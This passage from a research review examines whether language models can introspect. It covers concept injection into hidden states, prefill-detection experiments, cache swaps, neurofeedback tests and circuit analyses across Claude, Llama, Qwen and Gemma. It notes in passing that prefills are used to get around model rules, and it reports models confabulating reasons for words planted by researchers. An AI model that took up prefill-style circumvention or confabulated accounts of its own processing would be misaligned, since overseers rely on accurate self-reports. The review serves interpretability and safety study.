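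Here $|g|$ is the number of positions and $\psi$ is the score of a single hidden state. The measure predicted which answer the model would give, and strengthening one of the answers in the hidden states could change the final answer. The researchers then sorted the measure's values into three groups and asked the model to predict the group from 30 examples.

The models did better than chance, but Singh and colleagues matched their accuracy using classifiers that saw only two names, such as "France" and "New York". The classifiers used the numbers that represent those names before the model's first layer, and had no information about the false claim or the model's reasoning. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions. Random guessing would get about 33% right.

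| Model and answer | Model's own prediction | Classifier with two names |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, true answer | 46 | 50 |
| Llama 3 70B, false answer | 54 | 55 |
| Gemma 3 27B, true answer | 48 | 57 |
| Gemma 3 27B, false answer | 42 | 50 |

Singh and colleagues suggest that the classifiers picked up on simple properties such as how common a name is. Models tend to answer more accurately about well-known places and to be harder to mislead about them. The classifiers learned from more examples than the models had in their prompts, so the comparison isn't quite even. The comparison shows that the names contain enough information for the task, but not that the models relied on it.

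Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also have causal evidence. When they added a vector for the false answer to the hidden states, the model predicted a higher dominance for that answer and a lower one for the true answer. The text had not changed, so it can't explain the new prediction by itself. Singh and colleagues reply that the model may be estimating something from its representation of "New York", which the added vector disturbs. In that case, the prediction would depend on a hidden state, but the model wouldn't be predicting anything about its hidden states.

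### Feedback with nothing to read

Ji-An and colleagues also tested whether models could change their internal activity on request. When the model was told to imitate one of the labels after seeing the labelled sentences, its hidden states moved in the corresponding direction. Writing a kind or unkind sentence could be enough to cause this shift. The effect was much smaller, but still present, when the researchers supplied the sentence. Even then, the model may have been preparing to write a sentence of the requested kind, which would affect its hidden states while it processed the supplied one.

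A later redesign of this test, *In-Context Neurofeedback*, removes the labelled examples. The model must repeat one fixed sentence on every turn and try to maximise a score from 0 to 100, which is the only feedback it receives. The score comes from a probe on its hidden states, but the model isn't told this. In one condition the score rises as the probe's output becomes more positive, in another it rises as the output becomes more negative, and in a third it is random. The researchers used probes for sentiment, moral acceptability and truth, and gave four Llama and Qwen models 50 turns with each sentence.

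If a model could find out what raised its score and adjust its hidden states accordingly, those states should move in opposite directions in the first two conditions. But when measured with the sentiment probe at a middle layer, they drifted towards positive in all three conditions. The researchers compared the first two conditions at the last turn for every model, dataset and layer, using both the probe and the model's own description of the sentence. The difference was in the expected direction and statistically significant in 45 of 120 comparisons, but it was small in every one. More than half of the 45 involved sentiment, and only six involved Qwen3-32B.

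Chance would rarely produce 45 significant results, so the feedback probably had some effect. But that effect may not have been control, because the scores in the conversation changed even though the sentence stayed the same. Once the hidden states have drifted towards positive, the first condition gives high scores and the second gives low ones. A long run of high scores resembles praise, which could make the hidden states more positive. That would also fit the concentration of significant results in the sentiment data.

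These models may still be able to monitor their states, even though they didn't show reliable control over them. Changing a state on purpose requires more than detecting it, and a model given only a number must first learn what the number measures. In a more direct test of monitoring, the researcher would change the hidden state and ask the model only to report the change.

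## Changing a model's earlier internal states while the text stays the same

In ordinary use, the text determines a model's hidden states, so any reply that draws on a hidden state can also be described as a reply to the text. Researchers can separate the two by altering the hidden states in an earlier part of a conversation without changing the text. If only the words matter, the alteration should not affect what the model writes later.

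However, a large enough change to the internal states that later positions use is almost certain to alter the output. The effect is evidence of self-inspection only if the model's reports about its earlier state change in a way that matches the alteration, while unrelated answers stay the same.

Most of these experiments use concept injection. Researchers find a vector $v$ that stands for a concept and add it to a hidden state $h$ while the model runs:

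$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here $\alpha$ is the strength of the injection. To get a vector for "bread", Lindsey recorded a Claude model's hidden state just before the model replied to a request to talk about bread, then subtracted the average state for 100 other words.

### Disowning a word

A prefill is text that someone else writes into the model's side of a conversation. People use prefills to get around a model's rules, so it is useful for a model to detect them. In a prefill experiment, Lindsey asked a Claude model what word it thought about when it read a sentence, such as "The painting hung crookedly on the wall", and prefilled the reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread". Lindsey then asked whether the model had meant to say that or whether it was an accident, and the model typically called it an accident.

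Lindsey then repeated the conversation word for word while injecting the vector for "bread" at the tokens of the sentence. Claude Opus 4.1 now accepted the word as its own more often. In one case it wrote that it had meant to say "bread" and gave a reason why bread had come to mind, then backed away because the reason was so strange. In another case it gave a more plausible reason and stood by it. Both reasons were confabulations, since Lindsey had chosen the words.

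The experiment used 50 sentence-word pairs, and another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether each reply disowned the word. Injection made Opus 4.1 disown the word less often, but only at a limited range of layers, and the effect was strongest slightly past the middle of the network. Injecting about two thirds of the way through had no such effect, although that depth worked best when Lindsey asked the model to report injected concepts. Lindsey concludes that the two abilities use different mechanisms.

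Lindsey also injected the vector for an unrelated word, to check that the effect depended on the concept and not just on the disturbance from an injection. In a separate test, the model had to repeat the sentence during the injection, to check that it could still read the text. Injecting the bread vector on the tokens of the follow-up question, after the prefilled word, did not have a similar effect. It should have if the vector had just made the model more willing to accept anything about bread.

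Lindsey tested nine released Claude models, from Haiku 3 to Opus 4.1. Opus 4 and 4.1 had the largest reductions, and many of the others had smaller ones. The smaller reductions are weak evidence, because Lindsey took each model's largest reduction across five strengths and many layers. If a model disowned 80 per cent of the words on average, for instance, the result of 50 trials would typically vary by nearly 6 points by chance, so the largest of many reductions would be above zero even if the injection did nothing. This is less of a concern for Opus 4.1, because its effective layers were next to one another, which would be unlikely to happen by chance.

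### An intention or a changed context

A model could judge the prefilled word by recomputing what it would have said, or by looking up the prediction it made at the time. Lindsey calls this stored prediction an intention and argues that the Opus models partly rely on it. In this account, some attention heads (units within a layer that each compute attention separately) compare the word in the reply with the word the earlier states were leading to.

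However, Lindsey injected the vector at the tokens of the sentence, just before the point where the model's prediction for its reply forms. The injection would have changed that prediction, but it also changed how the model represented the sentence. Suppose the stored states now represent a crooked painting together with something about bread. If the model checks whether "bread" fits the sentence, the word will pass, and the model can accept it without representing any intention of its own.

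This reading still contradicts the claim that only the words matter, because the same words led to different answers. But the model may be judging whether a word fits the context represented in its hidden states, which is a judgement about the sentence and not about itself. One could test this by telling the model that a friend had read the sentence and thought of "bread", then asking whether the friend had meant to say it. If the injection changed that answer just as much, the original result would not require the model to represent its own intention.

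G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, ran a related test on Llama 3.1 70B without an artificial vector. They wrote pairs of prompts with the same number of tokens, one that left a choice open, such as "Think of a food", and one that named a topic, such as "Describe haggis". When they ran an open prompt 50 times, the model's choices were much more concentrated on one topic than they were before its later training. They take this as a sign that the model settles on a topic before it starts writing.

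The researchers told the model there was a 50 per cent chance that someone else had written the beginning of its reply, known as a prefill. The model had to answer the question and then say whether this had happened. When its reply to "Think of a food" began with the prefill "Haggis is", it tended to notice. It reliably detected short prefills in five of eight subject areas, where the probability of a "prefilled" verdict ranged from 0.56 to 0.99.

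They then replaced the cached keys and values for the user's message with those computed from "Describe haggis". The probability of a "prefilled" verdict fell below 0.01 in four areas and to 0.16 in the fifth. The replacement worked even when they made it just before the model analysed its finished answer, which left the states for the answer unchanged. They also tried the reverse, on replies where the model had chosen its own topic and correctly reported no prefill. Inserting the states from the other prompt could produce a false report of prefill in all eight areas, though in three of them it failed if they did it at the first token of the reply.

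G. and Lindsey interpret this as a comparison between the reply and a stored intention. They also tested whether the model detects a prefill from how surprising its tokens are. They found a representation of surprise in the hidden states, but the verdict stayed the same when they applied only the part of the replacement that lay in the directions for surprise and uncertainty. The rest of the replacement reproduced the full effect.

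The result has a simpler explanation. Replacing all the stored states for a message is much like giving the model a different message. Once the haggis states are in place, the model processes later text as if it had been asked to describe haggis, and any reader would find a reply about pizza out of place after that request. The model's verdict may therefore have changed because the swap changed the question. To show that the model consults an intention, the researchers would have to alter its choice of topic while leaving it able to repeat the original question.

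### Leaving the cache as the only route

An injection that continues while a model answers can influence the answer directly. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) avoided this by stopping the injection before they asked about it. They injected a vector representing a concept into layers 21 to 42 of the 64-layer Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while it processed an opening message and a fixed first reply. They then removed the vector and added a message asking whether the model detected an injected thought. They began the model's reply with "The answer is" and measured the probability that the next word would be "yes".

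The model wrote nothing during the injection, and the transcript was the same with and without it. Any difference in the answer therefore had to come through the cached keys and values.

With no background information, the average probability of "yes" was 0.2 per cent without an injection and 0.3 per cent with one. The researchers then added a document to the opening message. It explained how later positions can read earlier states through the cache, and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. With it, the probability was 0.8 per cent without an injection and 39.9 per cent with one. False alarms, meaning "yes" answers without an injection, rose by only 0.6 percentage points, even though a document arguing that models can introspect might have made the model say "yes" more often regardless.

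The injection also had little effect on factual questions with clear answers, such as whether humans can breathe underwater. On the question about injection, random vectors of the same size raised the probability of "yes" by an average of 0.24 points over 16 combinations of prompts, compared with 21.1 points for concept vectors. But injection shifted the answers to questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 points. With several of the prompts, it shifted these answers more than the answers about injection. Some of the effect may therefore come from injection generally disturbing answers the model is unsure of.

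The researchers also tested whether the model could identify the concept. They gave it a numbered list of nine concepts, in a different order each time, with "no injection" as a tenth option, and asked for the right number. They measured the result by mutual information, which is how much the model's choice reveals about the concept actually injected:

$$I = \sum_{i,j} P(i,j)\,\log_2 \frac{P(i,j)}{P(i)\,P(j)}$$

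Here $P(i,j)$ is the probability that the researchers injected concept $i$ and the model chose concept $j$. A model that identified all nine concepts perfectly would score $\log_2 9 \approx 3.17$ bits. The explanatory document raised the score from 0.61 bits to 1.05 bits, and 1.05 bits is about as informative as narrowing nine options down to four or five. The best prompt reached 1.66 bits.

The averages combine very different results for different concepts. With the explanatory document, the model almost always identified "programming" and "truth" and almost never identified "cats" or "bread". But it also often chose "programming" or "truth" when the researchers had injected something else.

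The identification scores come from layer 62, near the top of the network, because the signal was weaker in the output. The researchers converted the hidden states at each layer into word probabilities, using the step that normally follows the last layer. Signs of an injection appeared at about layer 48 and were strongest around layers 58 to 62, where the probability of "yes" came close to 100 per cent, then dropped sharply in the last two or three layers. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest, but did not test, three explanations for the drop: later training may discourage models from claiming unusual abilities, such claims may be unlikely in the text models learn from, or the model may fall back on "no" when a question is unfamiliar.

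In their forum post *Latent Introspection (and other open-source introspection papers)*, vgel, Vaněk and colleagues argue that even a small shift towards "yes" is meaningful if it occurs only after an injection. Some parts of the network may correctly promote "yes" while others push towards "no" whether or not there was an injection. This is a good reason to measure probabilities and not just the most likely answer. But a high probability at layer 60 doesn't show that the model was about to give that answer, because the remaining layers also help determine it.

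### How much depends on the prompt

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues combined four ways of describing the injection with six choices of background document. For each combination, they averaged the probability of "yes" after an injection and the probability of "no" without one, so guessing gives 50 per cent. When the prompt described the injection correctly, Qwen 32B's results ranged from 42 to 70 per cent, depending on the document. Its best result with any description was 84 per cent. They repeated the tests on two larger models, and the table compares all three when given the correct description.

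| Model | No document | Explanatory document |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 50.1 | 69.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 55 | 88.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.2 | 37.9 |

The document that helped both Qwen models made Llama perform worse than chance, mainly because Llama's false-alarm rate rose to 97 per cent. A poetic text about attention raised Qwen 32B's probability of answering "yes" to 47 per cent without any injection, and an injection then lowered it.

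A false description of the change could work at least as well as a true one. Qwen 32B scored 84 per cent when the researchers included the explanatory document but falsely told the model that they had changed its weights. The model evidently could not identify what kind of change they had made. It also scored 84 per cent when they replaced the document with filler text and asked only whether some concept seemed particularly salient. A model can answer that question correctly if the injected concept is still active, without detecting that anyone injected it.

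The same point applies to identifying the concept. The model had to give a number from a shuffled list, so a greater tendency to say "love" could not produce the right answer by itself. But if a representation of love persisted in the cache, the word "love" in the list might match it and stand out. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald have objected that such tests show that the effects of an injection persist, not that the model recognises them. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit. They claim only that the model can report whether a concept was injected, and which one, by reading a representation that persists, not that it represents this as a fact about its own state.

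### Finding the position that changed

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, asked models to locate a change in their internal states. The prompt listed ten words with labels, such as the digits 0 to 9. In some runs they injected a concept vector at one of the words, and in others they changed nothing. The model had to give the label of the affected word or answer "none". They took its answer from the probabilities for the first token of its reply, so it had none of its own earlier writing as a clue.

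The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over six sets of labels. Guessing among the ten positions would get 10 per cent of the injected runs right.

| Model | Position, after injection | "None", without injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 54.5 | 89.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.3 | 62.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66.0 | 87.8 |

The researchers used only the 300 concepts that each model located best in an initial screening of its vocabulary, so these figures don't apply to concepts in general. Two controls make the results more convincing. With random vectors of the same size, the models gave the correct position in at most 7 per cent of runs. When the researchers instead replaced the word in the text with the concept's name, the models located it at most 11 per cent of the time.

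Zou and colleagues then looked for the attention heads responsible. They ran the same prompt with and without an injection, and copied the outputs of selected heads from one run into the other. In each model, they found a group of 32 "gate heads" in the middle layers that affected whether the model reported a change. In a later layer, one or two "router heads" affected which position it reported.

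The next table gives the percentage of injected runs in which the model answered "none". In the middle column, the gate heads' outputs were set to what they would have been without an injection. In the last column, the gate heads were set the same way, and the router heads were given outputs from an injected run, so the router heads still carried information about a position.

| Model | Injected run | Gate heads reset | Gate heads reset, router heads informed |
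|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 37.7 | 81.5 | 76.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.3 | 60.7 | 53.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 23.8 | 80.7 | 73.7 |

The researchers also took a run with no injection and replaced the gate heads' outputs with those from a run with an injection at one position, and the router heads' outputs with those from a run with an injection at another. The models named the position from the router heads' run in about 38 to 40 per cent of runs, and the position from the gate heads' run in only 3 to 5 per cent. The two groups therefore do largely different jobs, although each has some influence on the other's.

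The study also partly explains why some concepts are easier to locate. An injection changes the keys $K$ at nearby positions, and may change the query $q$ at the position where the model answers. If the superscripts 0 and $I$ mark the runs without and with an injection, the attention score for position $t$ changes by

$$\Delta s_t = \frac{\Delta K_t\, q^{I} + K_t^{0}\, \Delta q}{\sqrt{d}}$$

where $d$ is the length of the key. The first term mattered more for correct answers. In the gate heads, the main change in the keys was only 1.08 to 1.22 times as large for easily located concepts as for difficult ones, but the query picked it up 1.20 to 1.80 times as strongly. A model's ability to report a change therefore seems to depend partly on whether its attention heads happen to be sensitive to that kind of change.

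Zou and colleagues argue that their results support a functional form of metacognition, because information about the position doesn't produce a report while the gate heads are reset. This shows that the report is more than a direct translation of the injection into a label. But any search for an odd item has to determine whether there is one and where it is. A model looking for a misspelled word in a list might use a similar mechanism, or even the same heads, and its report would be about the list rather than the model's own internal states. The researchers did not test whether the gate heads also respond when a prompt asks for an odd word in the text.

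### Artificial changes and natural ones

These injections are very different from anything that happens in an ordinary conversation. Zou and colleagues added vectors three to six times as large as the original hidden state, after the first layer in Llama and Gemma and the fourth in Qwen. If the vector is at right angles to the original state, the similarity between the old and new states, measured by the cosine of the angle between them, is

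$$\cos\theta = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\alpha^2}}$$

where $\alpha$ is now the size of the vector relative to the original state. With $\alpha = 6$, as in Llama, this is about 0.16, where 1 would mean that the direction had not changed at all. Little of the original state is left.

vgel and colleagues reason that if models can detect injected concepts, they should also be able to access states that arise naturally. That may be true, but a model that can notice a drastic change may still miss the small differences between one normal state and another. A preliminary test in *Latent Introspection* gives some reason for doubt. The researchers computed the cache for the first part of a conversation with a version of Qwen that further training had made misaligned, then switched back to the original model. This barely changed its answers about whether something had happened to it. The average shift was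 0.8 points, compared with 11.9 points for unrelated questions with no clear answer.

A 55-to-45 choice and a 99-to-1 choice also both come from normal states. In the closest test of this difference, Kumaran and colleagues lowered Gemma's stated confidence by moving a hidden state from one question to another, but they did not ask Gemma whether it would keep its answer.

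## Asking a model whether a concept has been planted in its activations

The prefill and delayed-question experiments are variations on a simpler test. An experimenter injects a concept into a model's hidden states and, during the injection, asks the model whether it notices anything. Lindsey ran this test on nine Claude models in 2025. Other researchers have since repeated it on open models and disagree about what it shows.

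### Lindsey's test

A researcher first tells the model that they can inject "thoughts" into its mind and will do so on half of the trials. The model's reply is a fixed "Ok". The researcher then asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.

Lindsey made vectors for 50 randomly chosen words in the same way as for "bread", then multiplied each vector by a chosen strength and added it at a single layer. The injection ran from the line break before the question to the end of the reply. Lindsey tried many layers and strengths. The best layer for Claude Opus 4.1 was about two thirds of the way through the network, and strengths of 2 and 4 worked about equally well. Very strong injections made the replies incoherent. Injections at later layers sometimes made the model mention the concept without identifying anything unusual.

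Claude Sonnet 4 graded the replies, counting one as a success only if it was coherent, claimed to detect a thought before mentioning the concept, and named the concept correctly. At the best setting, Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20 per cent of trials. None of the released models claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials without an injection. A model with a false-alarm rate above 3 per cent would probably produce at least one false alarm in 100 trials, so random claims can't explain the successes. Picking the best setting after trying many probably inflates the 20 per cent, but not by enough to account for all of it.

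An injected concept soon shows up in what a model writes, so it matters whether the model reports the concept before or after that happens. If a model writes about baking before it claims to detect a thought about bread, the claim fails Lindsey's internality criterion, because the model could have inferred the thought from its own sentences. In one of Lindsey's examples, the vector came from the difference between a prompt in capital letters and a control prompt. Opus 4.1 began its reply by reporting what appeared to be an injected thought and linked it to loudness or shouting. Nothing in the conversation up to then was about shouting, so the report must have depended on the hidden states.

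Naming the concept correctly is less impressive than the first step, noticing the injection, because a tendency to say "bread" could be enough to produce the word, as in Lindsey's example of the word "love". Lindsey therefore regards that first step as the part that needs explaining.

The same push towards talking about bread could lead to a "yes" indirectly, if claiming to detect a thought is the model's easiest way to raise the subject. Lindsey tested this by changing the end of the question, so that a model that detected nothing could talk about a concept of its choice. Opus 4.1 still detected 18 per cent of 50 injections. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Macar, Yang and colleagues used a prompt that rewarded detection but penalised any mention of a concept. The models they tested still detected a moderate share of injections, with no false alarms.

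Other details in the replies may be confabulated. Opus 4.1 described the shouting thought as "overly intense", for example, and the experiment provides no way to check that. Performance also varied by concept, and Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". Random vectors had to be much larger before the model detected any, and even then it detected only 9 in 100. When Lindsey left out the explanation and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, injection raised the share of "yes" answers from 20 to 42 per cent, but only 2 of the 50 replies suggested that the model had detected the injection.

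### A general push towards "yes"

The model usually answers "no" to this question. An injection that made it more inclined to say "yes" to anything, or less sure of whatever it was about to say, would produce more claims of detection even if the model were not monitoring its activations. Lindsey tested for this by injecting the same vectors while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally answers "no". The share of "yes" answers did not increase.

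Counting "yes" answers can miss a general push, however. A model's leaning towards "yes" is easier to compare across questions as a logarithm of the odds:

$$\ell = \ln \frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{no})}$$

Suppose an injection adds 2 to $\ell$ on every question. If $\ell$ starts at −3, the probability of "yes" rises from about 5 to 27 per cent. If it starts at −10, as it might for an absurd question, the probability stays below 0.04 per cent. An experimenter who only counted answers would conclude that the injection affected only the first question, even though it raised $\ell$ by the same amount on both.

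Researchers have therefore compared how much injection shifts a model's answers towards "yes" on different questions. According to Macar and colleagues, Victor Godet did this with Mistral 22B and found a similar shift for the question about injection and for questions such as "Do you believe that 1+1=3?" *Introspection or entropy?* tests other open models in a similar way, to see whether injection favours "yes" only on the introspective question or also on factual questions where the concept is irrelevant. It concludes that current open models meet neither Lindsey's internality criterion nor the one that requires a metacognitive representation. *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) likewise attributes the apparent success of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, at the yes-or-no question to a shift towards "yes".

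The same explanation works less well for larger models. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated Lindsey's test on Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B with 821 concepts. On simple questions whose answer is obviously "no", injecting a concept lowered the odds of "yes" instead of raising them.

They then made the control questions look more like the real one, and the results became less clear. With an injection at layer 30 and strength 6, Qwen answered "yes" in 29 per cent of its coherent replies when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and 16.3 per cent of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Both figures were lower than its rate of "yes" to the real question at that setting, but far too high for a model that is carefully checking its own state.

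Lederman and Mahowald also asked Qwen whether another model had received an injection. At many layers, Qwen answered "yes" about as often as when asked about itself. A "yes" at those layers is not good evidence that the model is reporting on its own state, although it might have detected a disturbance and attributed it to the wrong system. Lederman and Mahowald therefore based their later tests on the layers and strengths where Qwen rarely answered "yes" about the other model, and still found more detection than any of the controls could explain.

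Questions without a yes-or-no answer avoid this problem, because a push towards "yes" can't help a model choose the right answer. Godet later found that a model could detect injections at better than chance on such a task. In a fuller example, Zou and colleagues asked models which of ten words had an altered hidden state.

### Detecting a thought without knowing what it is

Lederman and Mahowald's main finding is about the difference between noticing an injection and naming it. The table gives the range across layers as percentages of coherent replies, including those that denied having thoughts.

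| Model | Claimed to detect a thought | Named the right concept | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 3.6 to 53.9 | 1.3 to 13.9 | 0 of 30 trials |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4.3 to 31.7 | 0.7 to 12.9 | 0 of 50 trials |

Thirty trials are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of several per cent, so false alarms could explain the lowest detection rates in the table, though clearly not the highest. Both models detected injections most often at layer 30, but they frequently named the wrong concept when they detected one.

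Qwen named a specific wrong concept in 4,733 replies, and in 3,542 of them (75 per cent) that concept was "apple". "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21 per cent. "Apple" seems to be Qwen's default example of a word, since Qwen gives it a probability of 97 per cent when someone simply asks for a word. Llama doesn't do this, and Lederman and Mahowald don't explain why it also guesses "apple" so often. Even with "apple" excluded, the models' wrong guesses tended to be more concrete and more pleasant than the concepts planted in them.

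If the models had partial access to the content of an injection, we would expect near misses, such as "cake" for "bread". Lederman and Mahowald found no sign that wrong guesses resembled the injected concept, and conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is. But the grading instructions asked for extreme leniency about what counted as correct, so some near misses may have been graded as correct and therefore been missing from the wrong guesses.

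Three further experiments support the conclusion without depending on wrong guesses. In the first, the researchers replaced the model's fixed "Ok" with the name of the concept, for instance "Bread." This raised Qwen's rate of correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points and its detection rate by up to 11.4. When no concept was injected, neither model claimed to detect a thought, even though the conversation still contained an out-of-place word. The detections therefore do not seem to come from noticing something odd in the text.

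In the second test, they stopped the injection at the end of the question instead of continuing it through the reply. Qwen detected about as many injections as before, but it mentioned the right concept much less often when the injection was at layer 50 or above. In the third test, they measured when each guess appeared. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into Qwen's replies, and correct ones came later, at about 43 words when the injection was at layer 35. This delay would be expected if the right word usually emerges because the injection gradually takes over the reply.

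Lederman and Mahowald don't think this counts against introspection. They compare it to the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's 1977 theory that people often make up explanations of their own mental processes after the fact. They conclude that open models do seem able to introspect, but that this gives them little information about the content of their internal states. Even such a limited signal could be useful for self-correction, because a model that detected only that something was wrong could go back over its answer without being able to identify the problem.

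A separate test of Llama 3.1 405B, which included layers 70, 90 and 100, found no replies that met Lindsey's definition of success. This may be compatible with Lederman and Mahowald's results. Llama 405B has 126 layers, so these are roughly the depths that worked best in Claude. But Lederman and Mahowald got their best results from Llama at layer 30, about a quarter of the way through, and their lowest detection rate at layer 70. An experimenter who chose layers based on what worked in Claude could easily miss the effect in another model.

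### Planted thoughts and strange prompts

Lindsey's test has only two kinds of trial, normal ones and ones with an injection. The model's hidden states are unusual on exactly the trials where someone has altered them, so a model that can only tell that its situation is unusual will do as well as one that can tell that someone has interfered with it.

Singh and colleagues separated the two by adding a third kind of trial, called "gaslight". The prompt tells the model that it is obsessed with a concept and that everything it wants to say relates to that concept. This should put the model in an unusual state, but the experimenters don't directly edit its hidden states. They tested several open models, using the layer and injection strength at which each model detected injections best.

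The models first had the same two answers to choose from as in Lindsey's test. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B reproduced the pattern Lindsey found in Claude, with a fair number of detections and very few false alarms on normal trials. If the test measured introspection, Llama would be considerably better at it than the Claude models. But Llama and Qwen3 also reported an injected thought on gaslight trials. Qwen2.5 72B almost never reported an injection under any condition.

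When the models could also answer that someone had manipulated the prompt, Llama performed near chance and tended to report an injection, while Qwen3 32B tended to report that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B largely reproduced Lindsey's results when given two possible answers but failed when given three.

A model that has just read that it is obsessed with sushi, and can answer only "injected thought" or "nothing", might reasonably choose the first, since someone did put the thought there by writing it. The failure with three answers is harder to defend, because a model could get every gaslight trial right just by reading the prompt, without introspecting. This failure suggests that the models' answers didn't closely track what the question asked, which makes it risky to infer any particular ability from their successes.

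Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may be responding to irregularity in general. If so, they respond to some kinds of irregularity more than others. Models mostly failed to notice Lindsey's random vectors, and in the delayed version of the test, random vectors had almost no effect at a size where concept vectors had a large one.

Singh and colleagues also grant that their test does not measure second-order representation. A system could represent its own states accurately and still fail because it cannot distinguish states that came from the prompt from states that came from a researcher, while a simple rule like the tripwire could pass. They think developers could probably train models to pass the three-way test, but that settling the matter would take evidence about how the model arrives at its report.

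### How Gemma detects an injection

Macar and colleagues injected vectors for 500 concepts into Gemma 3 27B at layer 37 of 62, and the model detected about 39 per cent of the injections. The detection rate ranged from 97 per cent for "trees" to zero for "monuments".

They first tested whether detected concepts simply happen to point in a direction that means "yes" to the network. If a single direction $d$ did all the work, the model would report an injection $v$ whenever $v \cdot d$ passed some threshold. It could then never detect both the difference between two concept vectors, $v_A - v_B$, and its exact opposite, since

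$$(v_B - v_A) \cdot d = -(v_A - v_B) \cdot d$$

and only one of these can be positive. Yet for 23.3 per cent of pairs of easily detected concepts, Gemma detected both. For pairs of concepts that it usually missed, the figure was 3.2 per cent.

A second test gave the same result. Each vector was split into the part along the direction separating detected from undetected concepts, and the remainder. Replacing the first part of easily detected concepts' vectors with that of a concept Gemma usually missed lowered detection from 66.1 to 39 per cent. Replacing the remainder instead lowered it to 44.4 per cent, so both parts evidently contribute to detection.

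To find the components responsible for detection, the researchers replaced the output of one MLP at a time with its average output from runs without an injection. An MLP is the block in each layer that processes each position separately after attention has moved information between positions. Replacing the output of the MLP at layer 45 had the largest effect, lowering detection from 39 to 24.2 per cent. No single attention head made much difference. Zou and colleagues did find attention heads that controlled reports of a change, but their models had to use attention to retrieve information from a list of earlier words. In Lindsey's test, the injection is still present where the model answers.

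Macar and colleagues then used a transcoder, which breaks an MLP's output down into many separate features, and found two kinds of feature that mattered. The first kind, which they call gates, push the model towards answering "no". Gates are most active when there is no injection. An injection makes them less active, and so does pushing the hidden state in the opposite direction. The second kind, which they call evidence carriers, sit mostly in the layers just after the injection. Each evidence carrier responds to pushes in one particular direction and suppresses the gates when active.

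In simplified form, if carrier $i$ responds to direction $d_i$, the activity of a gate is

$$g = \max\left(0,\; g_0 - \sum_i w_i \max(0,\, d_i \cdot v)\right)$$

where $g_0$ is its activity without an injection and the $w_i$ are positive weights. Any push that activates enough carriers lowers $g$, whatever its direction. This is why opposite injections can both lead to a "yes".

The researchers confirmed the main steps by intervening. When they reset the 200 strongest gates to their normal activity during injections, detection fell from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent. When they copied the gates' activity from runs with an injection into runs without one, Gemma reported a thought up to 25.1 per cent of the time. Removing the carriers' contribution roughly doubled the activity of the most important gate. But there are hundreds of thousands of carriers, and removing the top-ranked ones only modestly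 changed what Gemma reported.

Resetting the gates impaired naming much less. When the researchers began Gemma's reply with a statement that it had detected a thought, it named the right concept 46.2 per cent of the time with the gates reset, compared with 57.7 per cent with them undisturbed. This result, from a different model and a more direct method, supports Lederman and Mahowald's view that noticing and naming are largely separate.

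The circuit rules out the simplest version of the "yes" explanation, in which some concept vectors just point towards "yes", because the 200 features that most promoted "yes" had no meaningful effect on detection. A subtler version is still possible. Many of the gates are also active on text that leads up to negative answers, so they may belong to a general mechanism for saying "no", which any suitable disturbance can weaken. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that injection shifted answers to questions that people often get wrong, as such a mechanism would predict. A useful test would be whether the same gates respond when the question is about another model's injection.

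The findings also do not resolve Singh and colleagues' doubt about whether the circuit represents anything about the model's own processing. Macar and colleagues themselves describe the circuit as an anomaly detector, though a real and fairly elaborate one rather than an artefact, and that description seems right.

### Where the ability comes from

No developer trained these models to detect injections, so the ability must be a by-product of something else. Lindsey found that Claude models that had only been pretrained often claimed to detect thoughts that weren't there, and did no better than chance overall. Macar and colleagues found the same with Gemma. After pretraining alone, it reported a thought in 42.3 per cent of trials without an injection and about 40 per cent of trials with one.

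To find when in training the ability appears, they tested OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers have released a copy from each stage. The ability appeared after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of replies to make the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. It was absent after pretraining and after the next stage, in which the model learns to imitate good replies.

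The researchers then briefly trained the copy from the imitation stage further, in several ways. The table shows how much more often each version reported a thought with an injection than without one.

| Additional training | Detections minus false alarms (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| DPO | +14.4 |
| DPO with the preferences shuffled | +0.6 |
| Imitating only the preferred replies | −13.5 |
| DPO with the preferences reversed | −21.8 |

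The ability evidently depends on the contrast between good and bad replies and hardly at all on their subject. Training on any one subject area produced the ability to some extent, and it remained when any one area was left out.

Macar and colleagues did not identify why preference training has this effect. It may mainly teach the model to answer "no" reliably. The untrained Gemma answered "yes" about 40 per cent of the time, with or without an injection. The most important gate's behaviour is consistent with this explanation. The gate is typically very active without an injection and less active with one, but this pattern is much weaker in the untrained model. If so, preference training may have taught the model to deny unlikely claims rather than to monitor itself, and injections happen to interfere with the denial.

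This would also explain how models could learn to report on hidden states even though nobody rewards accurate reports. But it makes the ability seem less general, because a by-product of learning to say "no" might not extend to other questions about the model's states.

### Trained denials

Later training also teaches models to deny having thoughts or feelings, so a model may answer "no" to Lindsey's question even if it detects the planted concept. Keeling (2026) reports in *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* that safety training makes models less inclined to attribute minds to themselves, animals and natural objects. Removing the direction in the hidden states that controls refusals reverses this effect.

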